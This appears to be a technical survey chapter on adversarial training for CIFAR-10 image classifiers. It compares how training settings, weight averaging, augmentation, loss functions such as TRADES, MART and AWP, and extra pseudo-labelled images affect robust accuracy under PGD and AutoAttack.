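Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 published methods and found little consistency. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and the batch size (the number of images per update) ranged from 32 to 256. The methods used three different values of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update in proportion to its size.

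Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. Their default recipe was plain PGD training for 110 epochs with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, early stopping, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the standard method for updating weights. A WRN-34-10 trained this way scored 52.19% under AutoAttack and 56.60% under ten-step PGD. The table shows how each change affected that network. The batch-size rows use PGD because Pang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack in those experiments.

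| Setting | Change from the default | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 5×10⁻⁴ to 2×10⁻⁴ | 48.72 | −3.47 |
| Weight decay | 5×10⁻⁴ to 1×10⁻⁴ | 46.43 | −5.76 |
| Optimiser | SGD to Adam | 46.52 | −5.67 |
| Optimiser | SGD to AdamW | 45.79 | −6.40 |
| Batch size | 128 to 512, same learning rate | 50.17 (PGD) | −6.43 |
| Batch size | 128 to 512, learning rate also times four | 55.49 (PGD) | −1.11 |
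| Training attack | fewer steps on some images | 49.44 to 50.19 | −2.75 to −2.00 |
| Label smoothing | none to 0.2 | 53.00 | +0.81 |
| Batch-norm mode | training to evaluation | 51.93 | −0.26 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | none to 10–20 epochs | 51.75 to 52.13 | −0.44 to −0.06 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same baseline ten times, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Warm-up, which gradually raises the learning rate at the start of training, therefore makes no clear difference.

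Weight decay has a large effect on robust accuracy. The gap between the lowest and highest weight decay is 7.15 points under ten-step PGD and 5.76 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy moved by less than 0.3 points, so anyone tuning only for clean accuracy could miss the effect. Networks with low weight decay learn faster at first and overfit sooner. To test whether they only needed to stop earlier, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 40, just before the overfitting began. The networks with low weight decay then matched the others on clean accuracy but were still less robust.

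The commonly used weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ probably spread from the original code of Mądry and colleagues, and it lowered the robust accuracy of other methods too. Raising it to 5×10⁻⁴ increased the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-20 trained with TRADES from 50.59% to 54.39%. This put TRADES, a 2019 method, back at the top of the AutoAttack list for networks trained without added images. Until then, differences in weight decay could easily have caused the reported differences between new methods.

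Batch size matters mostly because the learning rate has to change with it. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, but raising the learning rate in proportion recovers most of the lost robust accuracy. The result for Adam and AdamW, two optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, is less conclusive because Pang and colleagues tested them with one initial learning rate and a schedule built for SGD.

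Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class somewhat below 1, which keeps the network from becoming overconfident. It raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point under several strong attacks. Pang and colleagues urged caution, however, because label smoothing can mask gradients.

Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values, using either the statistics of the current batch (training mode) or stored averages (evaluation mode). The setting in the table applies only when the program computes the training attack. Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

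Shortening the training attack raised clean accuracy by more than two points. It lowered robust accuracy by about one point at most under ten-step PGD, but by two to three points under AutoAttack.

The learning-rate schedule also affects robust accuracy. On a WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues got 50.80% with the usual two sudden cuts, 47.49% with a cosine-shaped decline and 47.73% with an exponential one. Rice and colleagues found that smoother schedules overfitted too, and that their best checkpoints were worse than those from sudden cuts. But for a much larger network with added images and weight averaging, Gowal and colleagues found the cosine schedule better by 0.24 points.

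### The same loss and network type, 8.15 points apart

These results make it possible to look closely at the gap between the leaderboard's 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues and the 52.19% of Pang and colleagues. RobustBench lists the 2017 network as a WRN-34-10. Both teams trained with cross-entropy on PGD-attacked images, with an initial learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128, attack steps of 2/255 and batch normalisation in training mode. The known differences are these:

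| Setting | 2017 network | 2020 network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| Epochs | 200 | 110 |
| Learning-rate cuts | epochs 100 and 150 | epochs 100 and 105 |
| Early stopping | none | best checkpoint under ten-step PGD |
| Steps in the training attack | 7 | 10 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 87.14 | 86.07 |
| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 44.04 | 52.19 |

The networks may not be identical either. The Mądry team's architecture derives from a "w32-10 wide" model in Google's TensorFlow collection, according to *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the page where the team released its code and network. Mądry and colleagues also standardised the pixel values of each image separately, a step Pang and colleagues do not list among their settings.

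Pang and colleagues also trained their network with the old weight decay and got 48.72%. Raising the weight decay thus accounts for 3.47 of the 8.15 points, and the other differences together account for 4.68. Nobody has separated those, but early stopping is probably the main one. Rice and colleagues trained with the higher weight decay and ten attack steps. Without early stopping, their run ended at 48.6% under ten-step PGD, not far above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with a twenty-step attack. At its best checkpoint, the same run reached 56.8%, almost exactly what Pang and colleagues got under ten-step PGD.

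The 52.19% may be slightly too high. Pang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy and mention no held-out images, so they probably chose it on the test set. If the bias is about as large as in Rice and colleagues' experiment, it is a few tenths of a point, which hardly changes the comparison.

### Weight averaging and augmentation

Early stopping saves one good moment of a training run. Weight averaging combines many of them. After each update, the program also updates a second copy of the weights:

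$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here θ are the weights being trained, θ′ is their running average, and τ is a number just below 1. Training continues with θ as before, and only the evaluation uses θ′. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates, or about ten epochs at a batch size of 512. Averaging adds little computation because it needs no additional gradients.

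Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 1.41 points without added images and by 0.73 points with them. It also made the stopping point less critical, because the averaged weights held their higher accuracy for about 25 epochs, while the ordinary weights peaked only briefly after a cut in the learning rate.

Weight averaging does not eliminate robust overfitting, since the average gradually includes more overfitted weights. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues therefore asked whether averaging would work better if accuracy stayed level late in training. They tested this with data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. The usual form pads each image by four pixels and cuts out a random 32-by-32 section. CutMix, a stronger form, replaces a random square of one image with the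 matching part of another and mixes the labels accordingly. Three earlier groups, including Rice and colleagues, had found that such stronger augmentation did not improve robust accuracy.

The table gives Rebuffi and colleagues' results for a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack combined with the MultiTargeted attack. They don't directly state the CutMix figure without averaging, but it follows from their remark that an ensemble of two such networks scored 56.35%, 3.82 points more than a single network.

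| Augmentation | Without averaging (%) | With averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.50 |

Without averaging, CutMix is about a point worse than padding and cropping, consistent with the earlier failures, but with averaging it is 3.06 points better.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by the similarity between averaging weights and averaging predictions. An ensemble is more accurate than its members if they are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Adversarially trained networks tend to behave almost linearly over small regions, and for a linear function, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs. The averaged network therefore acts like an ensemble of recent versions of the network. With CutMix, these versions keep the same total accuracy until the end of training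 but differ on individual images. On the 10,000 test images, each of three checkpoints from one run made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made.

With padding and cropping, later checkpoints are worse than earlier ones, so a longer average includes bad checkpoints. Robust accuracy therefore peaked at τ = 0.9925 and then fell, while with CutMix a longer average was always better. The network trained without augmentation, in the first row of the table, fits this explanation less well. It should overfit badly, yet averaging improved it by 7.47 points, more than it improved the CutMix network.

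MixUp, which blends two whole images, also prevented the decline in robust accuracy late in training, but with weight averaging it beat padding and cropping by only 0.91 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys the fine detail a robust network needs, while pasting a patch keeps that detail intact.

On the much larger WRN-70-16, CutMix with averaging reached 60.07% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the earlier network of Gowal and colleagues. Rebuffi and colleagues also retrained the WRN-70-16 with padding and cropping and got 57.17%, so almost all of the 2.93-point gain comes from CutMix. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 87.25%. The method gained at least 2.9 points on every WideResNet they tried, but only 0.49 points on SVHN, where a pasted patch can easily bring in a digit that doesn't belong.

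### Why robust overfitting happens

Researchers still disagree about what causes this overfitting, though the perturbation radius clearly plays a part. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 training at radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and finds the overfitting mild at 2/255 and severe at the larger radii. It proposes an explanation based on the features a network learns for each class and which of them several classes share. Earlier work attributed the overfitting to noisy labels or to how the loss is spread over individual training images.

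*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies two main factors in the experimental literature. One is a sharp loss landscape, where small changes in the weights cause large changes in the loss. The other is that the network memorises training images it cannot classify robustly in any general way. The paper describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further theories, based on the stability of the training algorithm, the course of training and how complex a robust classifier has to be. It also cites proofs that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models.

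Robust overfitting disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images to the training of a WRN-28-10, even without weight averaging. A shortage of images is therefore at least part of the cause, and it would also make memorisation more likely.

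## Whether new loss functions beat plain PGD training

Better settings alone raised plain PGD training to 52.19% robust accuracy on a WRN-34-10. Meanwhile, other groups had been replacing the loss, often measuring their gains against plain training with poor settings. Under strong attacks, the best-tested new losses still beat the retuned network, but only by one to four points, and most of them lose some clean accuracy.

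### What each loss changes

Plain PGD training uses only attacked images and has no setting that controls how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts. Either the network misclassifies the unmodified image (the natural error), or it gets that image right but some allowed change flips its answer (the boundary error):

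$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

For the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, the natural error is 12.86% and the boundary error 43.10%, which add up to the 55.96% of images it loses under AutoAttack. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

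Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the classes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The KL term pushes the boundary between classes away from the images, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and the attack changes this to 50% each. The cross-entropy on the unmodified image is 0.11 and the KL term is 0.37. With β at 6, the total loss is about 2.3, nearly all of it from the change in the predicted probabilities.

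In the TRADES loss, the correct label appears only in the cross-entropy term. The attack maximizes the KL term, looking for the change that moves the network's prediction furthest from its prediction on the unmodified image, even if that prediction is wrong. The KL term is at its minimum at the unmodified image, so its gradient there is zero and the attack must start from a slightly altered copy. Pang and colleagues found that the published code creates this copy by adding a little Gaussian noise. TRADES won the final round of a robustness competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference.

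If the network misclassifies an unmodified image, the KL term of TRADES ties the attacked answer to a wrong one. Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) in 2020 to treat such images differently. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the loss as

$$L_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) + \gamma\,\big(1 - f_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

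BCE is a "boosted" cross-entropy on the attacked image. It adds a second penalty, −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability of any wrong class, so training also pushes that probability down. The KL term is multiplied by γ(1 − f_y(x)), which is larger when the network gives the correct class a low probability. With γ at its usual value of 6, the KL term has a weight of 0.6 when the correct class gets 90% probability and 4.2 when it gets 30%.

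Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) leaves the loss alone and attacks the weights as well as the images. Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|v\| \le \gamma \|\theta\|}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

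where v is a small change to the weights, limited in proportion to the size of the weights in each layer. The program attacks the images as usual, then moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the training gradient at that worse point and applies it to the original weights. Training therefore favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. AWP targets robust overfitting, and because it works with any loss, researchers can add it to plain PGD training or to TRADES.

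The most recent of the four, from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (NeurIPS 2024), reworks the KL term itself. Write z and p for the logits and probabilities on the unmodified image, and z′ and p′ for those on the attacked image. KL(p‖p′) has exactly the same gradients as

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j} \overline{p_i p_j}\,\Big((z_i - z_j) - \overline{(z'_i - z'_j)}\Big)^2 \;-\; \sum_i \overline{p_i}\,\log p'_i$$

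where a bar marks quantities that the program treats as constants. The squared part compares the gaps between logits on the two images, and its gradient reaches only the unmodified image's logits. The remaining part is a cross-entropy on the attacked image, with the unmodified image's probabilities as the target. Once the two parts are separate, each can have its own weight. The new loss also lets the squared part act on the attacked image's logits, and it replaces the weights p_i p_j, which can be unreliable for a single image, with averages over each class.

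### TRADES against early-stopped plain training

Rice and colleagues argued that early stopping alone could match virtually all the gains reported for newer algorithms over plain PGD training. Under PGD attacks, their plain network with early stopping had a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Their own TRADES run reached 44.1% at its best checkpoint.

Gowal and colleagues disagreed. They trained a WRN-28-10 with each loss, chose checkpoints on held-out images, and tested with a 40-step PGD attack and a much stronger suite that combines Auto-PGD with MultiTargeted. The table gives their results with and without 500,000 added real images. Under the stronger suite, the results for plain PGD training have a standard deviation over ten runs of 0.23 points without added images and 0.25 with them. The table has no figures for MART under the 40-step PGD attack.

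| Loss | Added images | Clean accuracy (%) | 40-step PGD (%) | Strong suite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 |
| TRADES | none | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 |
| MART | none | 80.51 | – | 51.93 |
| Plain | 500,000 | 90.93 | 61.46 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 88.36 | 61.11 | 59.45 |
| MART | 500,000 | 90.45 | – | 58.25 |

Under PGD, plain training and TRADES tie, as Rice and colleagues found, and plain training is slightly ahead with the added images. The strong suite lowers the plain network's robust accuracy by another 3.07 points but the TRADES network's by only 1.94. Under that suite, TRADES therefore leads by 1.11 points without added images and 1.04 with them. PGD overestimates the robustness of plain training more than that of TRADES, which explains much of the disagreement.

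The gain is probably not luck, since it is almost five times the standard deviation across plain PGD runs. The TRADES figure comes from the better of two networks, but at this level of noise that choice adds only about 0.13 points on average, even if the held-out images always pick out the better one.

Training settings also affected the comparison. The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues used the better 5×10⁻⁴ for plain PGD training. They therefore compared a well-tuned baseline with the published result of poorly tuned TRADES. Pang and colleagues retrained both methods under the same settings, which gives six matched comparisons under AutoAttack at 8/255. The batch-norm column gives the mode used to compute the training attack.

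| Network | Weight decay | Batch-norm mode | Plain: clean / robust (%) | TRADES: clean / robust (%) | Robust gain (points) | Clean loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 2×10⁻⁴ | training | 86.14 / 48.72 | 84.50 / 50.94 | 2.22 | 1.64 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5×10⁻⁴ | training | 86.07 / 52.19 | 84.04 / 53.83 | 1.64 | 2.03 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5×10⁻⁴ | evaluation | 87.38 / 51.93 | 85.48 / 53.80 | 1.87 | 1.90 |
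| WRN-34-20 | 2×10⁻⁴ | training | 86.73 / 49.03 | 84.50 / 51.18 | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5×10⁻⁴ | training | 86.97 / 53.26 | 85.87 / 54.22 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5×10⁻⁴ | evaluation | 87.62 / 53.14 | 86.43 / 54.39 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

TRADES beats plain PGD training under AutoAttack in all six comparisons. In the four at the higher weight decay, its lead averages about 1.4 points and is larger under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. On the WRN-34-20 with training mode, plain training is 0.17 points ahead under PGD but 0.96 points behind under AutoAttack.

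Weight decay mattered more than the loss. Raising it added 2.89 points to TRADES on the WRN-34-10, more than switching from plain PGD training to TRADES added in any of the six pairs. A plain PGD network with the higher weight decay beats a TRADES network with the lower one, 52.19% to 50.94%, so comparing the two losses without matching weight decay can reverse their ranking.

These are single runs, and some of the gaps could be noise. Pang and colleagues also trained the WRN-34-10 with TRADES at a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (0.0314). It scored 54.64%, against 53.80% at 8/255, and a gap of 0.84 points is hard to attribute to such a small change in radius. On the WRN-34-20, the same change made a difference of 0.03 points. Still, six wins out of six comparisons and the repeated baseline of Gowal and colleagues make a real gain of one to two points much more likely than none.

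### The cost in clean accuracy

In every matched pair above, TRADES lowers clean accuracy by about as much as it raises robust accuracy. It may therefore mostly trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, which plain PGD training can also do.

A simple way to make plain training more robust is to use a larger attack radius in training than in testing. Gowal and colleagues trained plain networks at a radius of 9.6/255 and tested them at 8/255. Without added images, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%, 0.10 points below TRADES, and clean accuracy was 83.60%, 0.86 points above TRADES. In this comparison, the TRADES loss added almost nothing to robust accuracy. With 500,000 added images, however, plain training at the larger radius reached only 58.77%, 0.68 points below TRADES. They found that TRADES did not benefit from a larger radius in the same way, possibly because it already manages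 the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

With no added images, the best combination of loss and training attack tested was the TRADES loss on images attacked using ordinary cross-entropy. It reached 52.76% robust and 83.01% clean accuracy, better than standard TRADES on both. With added images, it fell behind standard TRADES by 0.47 points. The reverse combination, the plain loss on images attacked using KL, reached 88.21% clean accuracy but only 48.53% robust accuracy. The training attack can therefore affect the result as much as the loss does, and papers that introduce a loss often change both.

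TRADES may lose some clean accuracy because of how it handles the unmodified image. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, observe that the KL term moves the prediction on the attacked image towards the prediction on the unmodified one, as intended, but also moves the prediction on the unmodified image towards the corrupted one. They found that the gradients of the two TRADES terms opposed each other in many layers.

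Waseda and colleagues' modified version of TRADES stops the loss from pulling the model's output on the unmodified image toward its output on the attacked one. It also keeps separate batch-norm statistics for unmodified and attacked images and adds a cross-entropy term on attacked images. On a ResNet-18, these changes raised clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged (48.54% before, 48.58% after). Blocking the pull without the separate statistics did not raise clean accuracy (80.90%), so the gain cannot be credited to that change alone. The result still suggests that TRADES loses more clean accuracy than its robustness requires. The squared part of the decoupled KL formula is this same pull on the unmodified image's logits. The decoupled loss keeps it and extends it to the attacked image, whereas Waseda and colleagues remove it.

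### MART and weak attacks

MART shows most clearly why new losses need to be tested against strong attacks. Without added images, it ties with TRADES at about 51.9% robust accuracy but has the lowest clean accuracy of the three losses, 80.51%. With added images, its robust accuracy is 58.25%, slightly below plain PGD training. Gowal and colleagues attribute the confusion around MART to the fact that it tends to create moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as 20-step PGD.

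Their most extreme example was a WRN-70-16 trained with MART and additional images. It classified 71.08% of test images correctly under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under the stronger suite. Judged by PGD alone, this 2020 network would have seemed more robust than any record holder before 2024. The same team also trained a record-setting WRN-70-16 with TRADES, weight averaging and a different activation function. It scored lower than the MART network under 40-step PGD, at 67.16%, but higher under the stronger suite, at 65.87%.

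On RobustBench, the MART entry, a WRN-28-10 trained with extra real images, has 56.29% robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with TRADES and extra images, has 59.53%.

TRADES can have the same problem, though apparently less often. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES runs score far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. A single run with either loss therefore needs a strong attack both to select the checkpoint and to produce a trustworthy final score.

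### Adversarial weight perturbation

AWP is the strongest case for a new objective. Its leaderboard entry, a WRN-34-10 trained without added images, has 56.17% robust and 85.36% clean accuracy. The network that Pang and colleagues trained with retuned plain PGD has 52.19% and 86.07%. AWP therefore gains 3.98 points of robust accuracy and loses 0.71 points of clean accuracy, a much better tradeoff than with TRADES alone.

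Not all of this comes from perturbing the weights, because the 56.17% network also uses the TRADES loss. With the plain loss, AWP scored 54.04%, a figure Waseda and colleagues copied from the AWP paper. The table compares these results with those of Pang and colleagues. The rows with and without AWP come from different papers, so the comparisons are close but not matched.

| WRN-34-10, no added images | Without AWP (%) | With AWP (%) | Difference (points) |
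|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 52.19 | 54.04 | 1.85 |
| TRADES | 53.83 | 56.17 | 2.34 |

Waseda and colleagues also list a TRADES network with AWP at 55.35%, which would reduce the second difference to 1.52 points. AWP seems to add about two points in this setting, slightly more than TRADES does.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) probably helps by reducing robust overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to this effect. The paper varied the size of the weight change on a ResNet-18. A small change somewhat raised the best robust accuracy reached during training, but a large one lowered it significantly, perhaps because the network had to use capacity to resist changes to its own weights.

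If AWP works by reducing robust overfitting, it should help less when something else has already reduced it, and results with extra real images support this. A WRN-28-10 trained with AWP and extra images reaches 60.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench, only 0.51 points above the 59.53% of Carmon and colleagues, and its clean accuracy is 1.44 points lower. Rebuffi and colleagues found that adding 500,000 images removed robust overfitting without AWP, so AWP had little overfitting left to reduce.

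Other remedies for overfitting compete with AWP. Weight averaging with CutMix reached 57.50% robust accuracy on a WRN-28-10, above AWP's 56.17% on the larger WRN-34-10. AWP does improve on early stopping, but its gain overlaps with those from averaging, augmentation and extra images, so adding up the gains from separate papers would count part of the same improvement several times.

### The decoupled KL loss with generated images

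The comparison most relevant to recent records is between two WRN-28-10 networks on RobustBench that each trained on 20 million generated images. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained one with TRADES, and it reached 67.31% robust and 92.44% clean accuracy. The other used the decoupled KL loss and reached 67.73% robust and 92.16% clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy rises by 0.42 points, or 42 test images, while clean accuracy falls by 0.28 points. The two networks are the same size and were trained on the same number of generated images, but the leaderboard does not list the remaining settings. Each figure also comes from a single network. If training runs at this scale vary as much as Gowal and colleagues' runs with added images, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

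Without added images, the new loss looks better. A WRN-34-10 trained with it scores 57.09%, which is 0.92 points above the AWP entry and 3.26 points above the TRADES network retrained by Pang and colleagues. This comparison is looser than the one with generated images because the networks come from different papers and may differ in augmentation, averaging and training length as well as loss. Like AWP, the new loss still seems to give a sizeable advantage when images are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful.

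### Weak baselines in later papers

Pang and colleagues published their baseline recipe in 2020, but papers have kept using weak versions of plain PGD training in comparisons. In 2024, Waseda and colleagues proposed a method that adds a loss term to keep the network's internal representations of unmodified and attacked images similar. For comparison, they retrained four older methods on a WRN-34-10. Of these, plain PGD training scored 46.26% under AutoAttack, MART 49.11% and TRADES 51.75%.

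Waseda and colleagues' robust accuracy for plain training is 5.93 points below the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues report for the same type of network, although clean accuracy is practically identical (86.06% and 86.07%). This makes TRADES look 5.49 points better than plain training, whereas the gain is 0.96 to 2.22 points in the matched pairs. Waseda and colleagues used the official code and default settings for TRADES and MART, but a separate simple implementation for plain training, with settings aligned to a public library. They trained their own method with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴.

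The same thing happened on a ResNet-18, where Waseda and colleagues report 42.42% for plain training and 48.54% for TRADES. Pang and colleagues had got 48.51% with plain training on that architecture, so better settings alone can produce almost all of the apparent gain from TRADES in that comparison.

A weak baseline also exaggerates the new method's gain. On the WRN-34-10, the method reaches 50.77% robust accuracy, 4.51 points above the plain network in the same paper but 1.42 points below the plain network of Pang and colleagues. With weight averaging it reaches 54.03%, but the plain baseline had no averaging. The paper's main claim, about the balance between clean and robust accuracy, holds in a weaker form. Without averaging, the method's clean and robust accuracy sum to 141.66, compared with 132.32 for its own plain baseline and 138.26 for that of Pang and colleagues. Against the stronger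 baseline, the advantage shrinks from 9.34 points to 3.40, all from clean accuracy.

### Fixed settings in the FastAT Benchmark

Researchers can avoid such problems by training every method in the same code with the same settings. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) did this for fast adversarial training, which saves compute by replacing the multi-step attack with one or a few quick steps. The benchmark doesn't include TRADES, MART or AWP, so it cannot rank them. It tests many other changes to the objective, such as penalties for predictions that vary among slightly altered copies of an image and for gradients that change direction near it.

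Pan and Yao compared 19 fast methods with plain PGD training, run with and without weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, the same augmentation and no added images. They chose each checkpoint on 1,000 held-out images and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the two plain versions, the three best fast methods, and the simplest fast method, which trains on single-step attacks without further safeguards.

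| Method | Clean (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 85.35 | 48.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| Plain PGD training, weight averaging | 82.36 | 55.05 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
| NuAT (consistency penalty) | 80.98 | 55.33 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 80.68 | 56.69 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI (attack starts from earlier gradients) | 79.72 | 56.43 | 49.89 | 2,647 |
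| Single-step training | 69.17 | 42.99 | 37.28 | 1,996 |

Plain PGD training with weight averaging has the highest AutoAttack score. Without averaging, it scores below 15 of the 19 fast methods. Whether the new methods "match or surpass" plain training, as Pan and Yao put it, therefore depends on which version is the baseline. Averaging adds 6.16 points here, more than any change of loss did in the matched comparisons above. The unaveraged baseline also looks weak, since Pang and colleagues got 48.51% on a ResNet-18 without averaging, though with a different learning-rate schedule and no label smoothing.

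The ranking also depends on the attack here. LIET leads averaged plain training by 1.64 points under ten-step PGD but trails it by 0.50 under AutoAttack. The fast methods mainly improve speed, with the best three coming within 0.6 points of the top score in about 40% of the time.

Some of the gains also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, averaged plain training is again first, with 26.90% against 26.64% for LIET. NuAT, the best fast method on CIFAR-10, scores only 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and varies widely between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, LIET scores 19.88% and averaged plain training 19.77%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the plain method.

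## Extra real images

Adding 500,000 real photographs to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set raised robust accuracy by seven to nine points, whereas a new loss function raised it by about two points at most in close comparisons. The added photographs had no human labels, so researchers labelled them with an ordinary classifier.

### Why robust accuracy needs more images

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported that a wide network with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 learned to classify almost every attacked training image correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. The network scored about 87% on unmodified test images, so ordinary accuracy carried over to new images much better than robustness did. Robust overfitting explains part of the 50-point gap, but even with early stopping Rice and colleagues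 got only 56.8% under PGD.

Schmidt and colleagues then asked how many examples a learner needs, in a model simple enough for proofs. The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad \|\theta\| = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \sim d^{1/4}$$

Here θ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know, with entries of about size 1, and g is random Gaussian noise. When d is large, the noise in any single number is much larger than the signal, but combining all the numbers still reveals the class. One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies each number of a new example by the matching number of the labelled one, adds up the products and takes the sign. With high probability, this rule is wrong at most 1% of the time.

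Robust accuracy against changes of up to ε per number takes far more examples. The required number n lies between two bounds:

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, robust learning needs twice as many examples when each example is four times as large, while ordinary learning still needs only one.

This difference arises because the attacker's many small changes add up. A rule learned from one example gives each number a weight that is mostly noise, of size about σ. On an unmodified example, the noisy contributions largely cancel. But an attacker can shift every number by ε in the direction set by its weight, which changes the rule's output by about εσd, while the signal is only about d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the signal exceeds the attacker's effect once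 n is well above ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√d.

The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. With too few training examples, even the best estimate of θ has entries smaller than ε. An attacker can then shift each test example by that estimate, and no algorithm trained on only the original examples can tell the two classes apart.

Schmidt and colleagues showed that the amount of data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Photographs differ from the Gaussian noise around two points in their first model. In their second model, every number is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each number undoes the attack completely and again needs only one example. A similar thresholding layer helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The theory shows that robustness can require more data, but the evidence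 that it does on CIFAR-10 comes from the experiments with added images.

### Why the images need no human labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) observed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that robustness mostly requires a network to give the same answer for an image and slightly altered versions of it, whatever that answer is. The KL term in TRADES, for example, uses no label. An ordinary classifier trained on 50,000 labelled images is already 96.0% accurate, so its answers on new images, known as pseudo-labels, can replace human labels.

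They proved that, in the Gaussian model, a learner with just enough labelled examples for ordinary accuracy can become robust by labelling further examples itself. Their bound on the number of unlabelled examples is 72 times their bound for labelled ones, but both grow at the same rate. If half of the added examples belong to neither class, the learner needs about four times as many.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently developed the same idea in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). Groups led by Zhai and Najafi did too, but their experiments removed labels from existing benchmark images and added no new images to CIFAR-10.

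Two experiments support the claim that labels matter little. Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images to the core training set of SVHN, the house-number dataset. At a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 75.3% to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and to 86.4% with the true labels. Uesato and colleagues corrupted the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy barely changed until more than 20% of them were wrong, and with half of them wrong it fell by less than ten points.

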